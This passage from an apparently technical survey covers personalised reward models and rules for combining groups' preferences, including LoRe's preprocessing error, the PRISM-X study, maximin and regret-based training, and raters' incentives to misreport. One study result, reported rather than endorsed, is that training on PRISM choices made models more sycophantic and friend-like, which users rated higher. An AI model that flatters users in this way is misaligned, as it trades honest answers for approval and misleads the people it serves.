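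Even with the corrected code, LoRe overfitted, predicting 99.5 per cent of the training choices on Community Alignment but only about 61 per cent of the held-out ones. Eldagla and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used LoRe's code and gave both methods the same data.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers said in private correspondence that the preprocessing error had affected their published figures. No public correction appears to exist. It is also unclear how the error produced those figures, since the paper reports 71 per cent for PRISM, not 98. A single shared reward could have used the brackets just as easily, yet it scored much lower. Until someone publishes corrected results, LoRe's ten-point gain for new people on PRISM is not good evidence for personalisation.

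Two simple checks would have exposed the problem. The first is to test one person's reward on another person's choices. It would also have scored about 98 per cent, because the brackets mean the same thing for everyone. The second is to compare the score with how consistently people choose. In the small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices only 68 per cent of the time, so 98 per cent is implausibly high for human choices.

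### Asking the same people two years later

The best direct evidence comes from people who tried models trained on their own choices. In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries for *PRISM-X* (2026), two years after they gave their original ratings. Each person talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 side by side, without knowing which was which.

One of the four versions was trained on everyone's PRISM choices with ordinary DPO. Another was trained with P-DPO, which also learns a short code for each person and adds it to the prompt. The third was given a written description of the person, and the fourth was the original model. The table shows which version people preferred after one reply and how they rated the full conversations on a 100-point scale.

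| Version | Chosen after the first reply | Rating relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Training on a person's own choices and other people's, without a personal code, produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Adding the code raised ratings by another 1.46 points, a statistically significant difference. But when people ranked the four conversations, the trained versions with and without the code did not differ significantly. Both wrote longer replies than the other versions, and people tended to choose longer replies. Length probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings between the two trained versions, because their first replies were about equally long.

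This is modest evidence that PRISM contains usable information about individuals. The evidence would be stronger if participants had also tried the personalised model with someone else's code. Without that comparison, the gain could come from differences in how P-DPO and DPO train the model.

Higher ratings may not mean better answers, either. Training on PRISM choices made the models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend, and people gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits.

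Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four versions in almost the same order as the real ones. But when given a person's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified their favourite only 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. Simulated participants can therefore help compare methods on average, but they are a poor way to check whether a model suits a particular person.

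### How much there is to gain

Before choosing a personalised method, a developer can estimate the most it could help. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this the "room for personalization" and define it as the gap between the accuracy of a shared reward and the highest accuracy possible given how consistently people choose.

In the 80/20 example, accuracy can improve by at most 12 points, from 76 to 88 per cent. Repeated questions help to estimate this ceiling, but it can be higher than the rate at which raters repeat their own choices, which is only 79 per cent here. For example, someone who picks the short answer nine times out of ten makes the same choice twice 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts "short" for that person is right 90 per cent of the time.

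Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Two contain simulated people, and the third contains the real choices of the five raters who judged the most Reddit summaries.

| Dataset | People | Pairs on which anyone disagrees | Each person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries (real) | 5 | 49% | 81–87% |

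Personalisation helped more when people disagreed more. It helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers had deliberately given people opposite preferences, and the gap between methods reached 36 per cent when people strongly disagreed. On the Reddit summaries, all the methods performed about equally well except one that put a few of the person's past choices in a prompt, which did worse. Five raters working under strict instructions are a very small sample, but the result fits those from PRISM and Community Alignment.

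PersonalLLM shows that average accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. One of its eight simulated people agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The shared reward failed to capture this person's preferences, but a separate reward trained only on their choices succeeded. A method that combined shared and personal learning had the best average accuracy but only partly captured the minority's preferences.

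Dong and colleagues also looked for side effects. They took a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well, trained it further on individual people's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. Its performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 per cent after training on the simulated people, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit raters.

The decline is in the reward model's judgements, and a policy trained with that model might behave differently. Some of the decline may also come from further training on a narrow dataset, regardless of whose choices it contained. Still, a developer should run safety tests on personal rewards as well as the shared one, particularly for people whose tastes are far from average.

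### A benchmark built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a ready-made test with 2,830 pairs of answers to real users' questions. An existing dataset supplied criteria for what each user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet those criteria and another to avoid them, and human annotators checked the results. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

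The annotators rated the first answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second answers about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say the two differ only in personal fit. But the annotators also rated the second answers less helpful in general, with averages of 4.30 to 4.55 compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the first.

The benchmark results also suggest that general quality plays a part. The table shows accuracy on the three topics. The first four models are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

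| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with no information about the user | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

Gemini had the best scores of the models tested, although it was given no information about the users. It had also generated the answers, which may have raised its scores. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like. Whatever the reason, a personalised method would have to beat roughly 76 per cent on this benchmark, rather than 50 per cent, to show that information about the user helps.

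PAL's poor result is little evidence of how well PAL works. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same person. The benchmark also tests whether an answer meets written criteria, and nobody chose between the two answers. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a method correctly infers differences from people's choices.

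### Auditing inferred groups with named ones

A developer can leave country and age out of training and still use them to check the results. Wu and Bodhwani point out that accurate predictions for individuals do not show that a system covers the disagreement in a population. Average accuracy can look good because the method works well for the people who supplied most of the data.

For the audit, the developer stores the country and age-group labels separately from the training data, trains the model without them, and then calculates held-out accuracy for each group. It does this for both the shared reward and the personalised one, to see which groups benefit from personalisation.

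Suppose again that half of the 100 raters are under 40, and that 15 of the 20 who like detail are among them. A shared reward that always predicts the short answer correctly predicts 69 per cent of the younger raters' choices and 83 per cent of the older raters'. If a bottom-up method places everyone correctly, accuracy rises to 87 per cent for the younger raters and 89 per cent for the older ones. If accuracy for the younger raters stayed near 69 per cent, the developer would know that the method had missed a taste common among them.

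More of the younger raters prefer detail, and in this example people who prefer detail choose less consistently. This explains the remaining gap of two points, which is not a fault in the method. A developer who finds low accuracy in one group should therefore check how consistently its members choose before blaming the model.

Small groups make the audit less reliable. If a country has 25 people with 15 held-out comparisons each, the standard error of its measured accuracy is at least 2.5 percentage points, and probably more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The developer could not tell with confidence whether the true accuracy was 60 or 64 per cent.

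Named labels can also help explain what a method has found. If nearly everyone in an inferred group comes from one country, the group may reflect that country's values, or only the language and topics of the prompts from that country. The developer should therefore check the group on prompts that people from several countries have judged in the same language.

Measuring accuracy separately for each rater is still necessary alongside the audit, because it would reveal the twenty raters who like detail even if they were spread evenly across countries and ages.

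## Turning several people's rewards into one model's behaviour

Suppose these checks confirm that the eighty and the twenty want different answers. The developer then has two rewards, whether it named the groups or inferred them. It can give each group its own policy, or give everyone the same policy and choose a rule for weighing the groups against each other.

### One policy or several

Suppose the developer has three policies to choose from, with these average scores:

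| Policy | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 7 |

If the majority gets the first policy and the minority gets the third, each group gets its favourite, but the system has to recognise who is asking. If it mistakes a minority member for a majority member, that person gets 1 instead of 7, when the second policy would have given 5. Separate policies are better than the second policy for the minority only if the system recognises its members more than two-thirds of the time, and for the majority only if it does so more than half the time.

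In the 80/20 example, one choice from each newcomer would be enough, because 80 per cent of the minority pick the detailed answer. Real differences may be much harder to detect. In the tests on Community Alignment, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than someone else's.

Separate policies have other risks. Each needs its own safety tests, and a small group's policy has less data to learn from. A system that records people's groups may store political or religious leanings they never disclosed. Training on one group's opinions can also change how readily a model flatters its users, as the experiment with Democrats and Republicans suggested.

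Some behaviour should not vary between groups. People with different politics should get the same facts about a vaccine, and a dangerous answer can hurt people other than the user who wanted it. Other answers, such as a public notice or a reply in a shared chat, have many readers at once. For these, the developer needs a single policy and a rule for choosing it.

### Four rules for weighing groups

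The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the highest average score, weighting each group's score by the group's size. The maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest score for its worst-served group. A third rule multiplies the groups' scores and chooses the policy with the highest product. A fourth chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is how far a group's score falls short of what it would get from its favourite policy.

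| Policy | Weighted average | Lowest score | Product | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **6.6** | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 5.8 | **5** | **30** | **2** |
| Third | 4.6 | 4 | 28 | 4 |

The average favours the first policy, and the other three rules favour the second. Only the average depends on the groups' sizes, so the other rules would give the same result even if the minority were one person in a thousand. This protects small groups, but it also gives a cluster produced by chance as much weight as a real group.

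### The arbitrary zero

Adding 10 to every minority score makes them 11, 15 and 17. No comparison could show that the new scores are wrong, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of a group's rewards arbitrary for every prompt.

| Policy | Weighted average | Lowest score | Product | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **8.6** | **8** | 88 | 6 |
| Second | 7.8 | 6 | **90** | **2** |
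| Third | 6.6 | 4 | 68 | 4 |

Maximin now favours the first policy, although nobody's preferences have changed. Regret still favours the second, because the constant cancels when we subtract one minority score from another. The average ranks the policies in the same order as before, since every policy gains two points. The product still narrowly favours the second policy, but any constant above 11 would make it favour the first.

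Choices therefore give some information about how much a group prefers one answer to another, but none about how well off the group is. From comparisons alone, we cannot tell which of two groups a policy serves worse, which we must know to apply maximin.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing each group with its own best case, but it still requires a point to mean the same for both groups. The size of a reward difference depends on how consistently people choose. If the minority's scores were more than twice as large as they are now, regret would favour the third policy. Ranking the policies by the product of the groups' scores would still give the same order, because doubling one group's scores doubles every product.

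Regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the developer adds a fourth policy that scores 0 for the majority and 12 for the minority. The four policies' highest regrets are then 11, 7, 5 and 8, so the rule now selects the third. The minority gains from the addition of an extreme policy even though the rule does not select it.

To compare reward levels between groups, a developer needs more than people's choices between answers. It could also ask people whether each answer is acceptable and set zero reward at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, much as Safe RLHF did with its safety labels. Even then, the levels may not be comparable, because one group may have a stricter standard for what is acceptable.

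### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues base MaxMin-RLHF on the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. After inferring the groups and their rewards, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a training step to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The group may change from one round to the next.

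The published algorithm has no step for aligning the rewards' zero points. In the 80/20 example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives short and detailed answers equally often. The rewards fit both groups' choices perfectly whichever answer is set to zero, but the best policy under maximin changes. If the detailed answer has a reward of zero for both groups, the short answer is worth 2.20 points to the majority and −1.39 to the minority. The minority always has the lower score, so the best policy is the minority's own, which gives the short answer 20 per cent of the time. If the short answer has a reward of zero instead, the majority always has the lower score, and the best policy gives the short answer 90 per cent of the time.

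Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the language model Tulu2-7B with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 used each group's preferences to compare the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, first for group A and then for group B, which was the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
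|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about seven percentage points. For the difference between two such rates, the standard error is about ten points, or somewhat less if the same prompts tend to be easy for both models. For group B, maximin beat the single reward trained on 10:1 data by 10 to 15 points in each pair. None of these gaps is convincing alone, but their average is 11.8 points, with a standard error of about six if the three tests are independent. This is reasonable evidence that the minority did better under maximin.

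But according to the setup, the separate rewards were learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Maximin beats that row by an average of 4.3 points for group B and 1.4 for group A, well within the noise. The experiment does not show that maximin is better than balancing the groups in the data and training one reward, which is much simpler once a developer knows the groups.

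### Guarding against the worst loss

A developer can also apply the worst-case idea to DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives each group a loss $\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$, which measures how badly the policy's implied reward predicts that group's choices. Because minimising only the highest loss can make average performance poor, one version of the method minimises a combination:

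$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

The developer sets the group weights $\mu_g$ and the number $\chi$, which runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the arbitrary constant cancels.

In the 80/20 example, again with $\beta = 1$ and an evenly split reference model, weighting the groups by size and setting $\chi = 0$ gives the pooled result of 76 per cent short answers. Raising $\chi$ to 0.25 lowers the share to 62 per cent. At about 0.46 and above, it stays at 50 per cent, the same as in the reference model.

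High loss does not always mean that a policy serves a group badly. People who click at random have an average loss of at least 0.69 under any policy, and their loss reaches that minimum only if the policy leaves the relative odds of the answers they judged unchanged. With $\chi = 1$, one group of careless raters could therefore stop the policy from learning anything from the pairs they judged. Regret handles this case better, since a group with no preferences has zero regret under any policy.

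### Minimising the highest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to turn EM-DPO's separate policies into one. They compare the shared policy $\pi$ with group $k$'s own policy $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

The reward $r_k$ is the one that $\pi_k$ implies. Training starts with equal weights on the groups. Each round runs DPO on a few batches of comparisons, weighted by group, then calculates the regrets and gives more weight to the groups with higher regret. This only approximates minimising regret directly, which would require generating new answers and running every group's policy at each step.

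A variant that needs less compute trains no new policy and only chooses how to mix the existing ones. With the first and third policies from the table above, the best mixture uses the first policy 40 per cent of the time, which gives each group a regret of 2.4. Under the second policy, the highest regret of any group is 2, so a good compromise can be better than any lottery between the groups' favourites.

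The table shows the highest regret of any inferred group in the two datasets described earlier, where simulated raters followed either invented personalities or countries' survey answers.

| Method | Survey answers | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Shared policy trained to reduce regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Single DPO policy | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Even mixture of the groups' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the method lowered the highest regret by 46 per cent on the survey data and 17 per cent on the personality data. On the survey data, one group had a regret of 1.73 and the other three had none. A policy slightly closer to the first group's would normally have lowered the highest regret further, so the approximation may not have found the best compromise.

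These figures also depend on the inferred groups being correct, because each group's regret is calculated using a reward taken from that group's own policy. EM-DPO recovered the three personalities poorly, so low regret on that data is weak evidence that the shared policy would serve the real groups well.

### Giving each group a target

Xiong and Singh extend their projection method to groups that share objectives but weigh them differently. One group might care mostly about helpfulness and another mostly about harmlessness. Each group has a target region of average scores it would accept, and the developer chooses between two goals.

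The first goal, consensus, looks for a policy whose scores lie as close as possible to the area where all the regions overlap. The second minimises what they call malfare:

$$\Big(\sum_n \zeta_n\,d_n^{\,2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1,$$

where $d_n$ is the distance from the policy's scores to group $n$'s region and $\zeta_n$ is the group's weight. Suppose one policy has squared distances of 0 for the eighty and 9 for the twenty, and another has 4 for both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and $q = 1$, the first policy has a malfare of 1.8 and the second 4, so the first is better. With $q = 3$, the first has 5.3 and the second still has 4. A higher $q$ gives more importance to the group furthest from its target.

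The researchers tested consensus with two artificial groups, and their method got closer to the target than a variant of maximin training in seven of ten cases. For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, its distances from the target were within 0.001 of those in their earlier test with only the first group. The second group required only that neither score be negative, which hardly constrained the policy. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can find a compromise between groups with conflicting demands.

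### Mixing policies that already exist

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, address the arbitrary constant directly. They point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, maximin will largely ignore the others. Before comparing rewards, they therefore shift each one:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\big].$$

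If someone adds 10 to all of a group's rewards, the second term also rises by 10, so the result stays the same. One group's shifted reward therefore can't be lower than another's for every answer.

The shift also changes what maximin means. With the KL penalty included, each group's own best policy now scores zero, and any other policy scores below zero by the amount of the group's regret. Maximin on these rewards therefore minimises the highest regret. In the 80/20 example with $\beta = 1$ and an even reference model, the resulting policy gives the short answer 58 per cent of the time. The shift makes the groups comparable by convention, but does not measure whether they are equally satisfied.

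MPO blends policies already trained on single preferences, so it needs no further reinforcement learning. It uses the same formula as multi-objective decoding but adds a way to find the weights for the maximin rule. It samples answers from the reference model, estimates how much the policies differ under the current weights, and shifts the weights towards the blend where they differ most. In the 80/20 example, the majority's policy gets a weight of about 0.48, even though the majority is the larger group.

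Wang and colleagues tested the method on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with the language model Qwen 2.5-7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the original model's. The table shows each trained model's win rate on the quality where it did worst.

| Method | Weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | Strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
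| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MPO had the highest minimum in both settings, but with the weak penalty its answers were still less helpful than the original model's. The comparison covers named qualities, and Wang and colleagues leave inferred preferences to future work. MPO also has to keep every policy in memory and recalculate the weights when the developer adds another.

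### Raters who know the rule

People who know how a developer combines their preferences may have a reason to misreport them. Starting from the original scores, suppose the minority reports 2 instead of 5 for the second policy. Maximin, the product and regret then all select the third policy, which is the minority's real favourite. The majority can do the same by claiming to dislike everything except the first policy. If both groups exaggerate, the rules can no longer identify the compromise.

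Raters can sway the population-weighted average without stating any scores, by choosing their preferred answer more consistently to exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Someone who would honestly choose the detailed answer 80 per cent of the time has a reward gap of 1.39 points. Choosing it 98 per cent of the time raises the gap to 3.89, so the preference looks 2.8 times as strong. If all the minority's scores grew by that factor, the average would favour the second policy instead of the first.

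A better voting rule would not remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that under any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes and no element of chance, a voter can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by casting a false ballot, unless one person decides alone.

Inferring groups from people's answers gives them another way to manipulate the result. Because maximin ignores group size, ten users who agree to choose the same unusual answers might become a group with as much influence as everyone else. With named groups, they would have to lie about something the developer may be able to check, such as their country. A minimum group size would make this kind of collusion harder but could also exclude a real minority. Assigning comparisons at random also helps, since people then can't choose which ones to influence. Paid raters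 who never use the model have little reason to exaggerate their preferences, but users have more reason if their feedback shapes their own assistant.

### Who chooses the rule

Preference comparisons don't show whether a developer should use the average, maximin or regret. A bottom-up method may infer the groups, their rewards and each person's weights, but somebody still has to decide how much each group counts. In the methods above, they do this by setting $\chi$, $q$ or the group weights, or by choosing maximin or regret.

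A system's purpose sometimes suggests whose preferences should get more weight. Ding and colleagues give the example of a tutoring assistant that puts more weight on people who prefer guiding questions to brief answers. They also prove that if their method for choosing whom to ask favours poorly represented people strongly enough, and only one allocation is best for the worst-represented person, the method chooses that allocation whatever the weights are.

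A developer could learn the rule from past decisions. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes this approach along with other work at Carnegie Mellon University. The data then determine the rule, but the data are decisions about how much weight to give different people, and somebody has to choose whose decisions to copy.

In another project, the same researchers learn a set of reward functions from pooled comparisons, without rater identifiers, instead of using a single rule. If 76 per cent of raters choose the short answer, 76 per cent of the reward functions should prefer it. The system can then sample among the matching policies or show several answers. But as the section on collecting comparisons explained, very different populations can produce the same shares, so these reward functions need not describe real groups. The researchers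 also show that a developer can remove extreme reward functions and still match the shares, but this might remove a very small minority's view.

Their third proposal is a portfolio, a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of many possible rules. With the original scores, the first and second policies would cover all four rules in this section. A person could choose between the two by reading sample answers from each instead of picking a formula, but would still have to judge how much the majority should give up for the minority.
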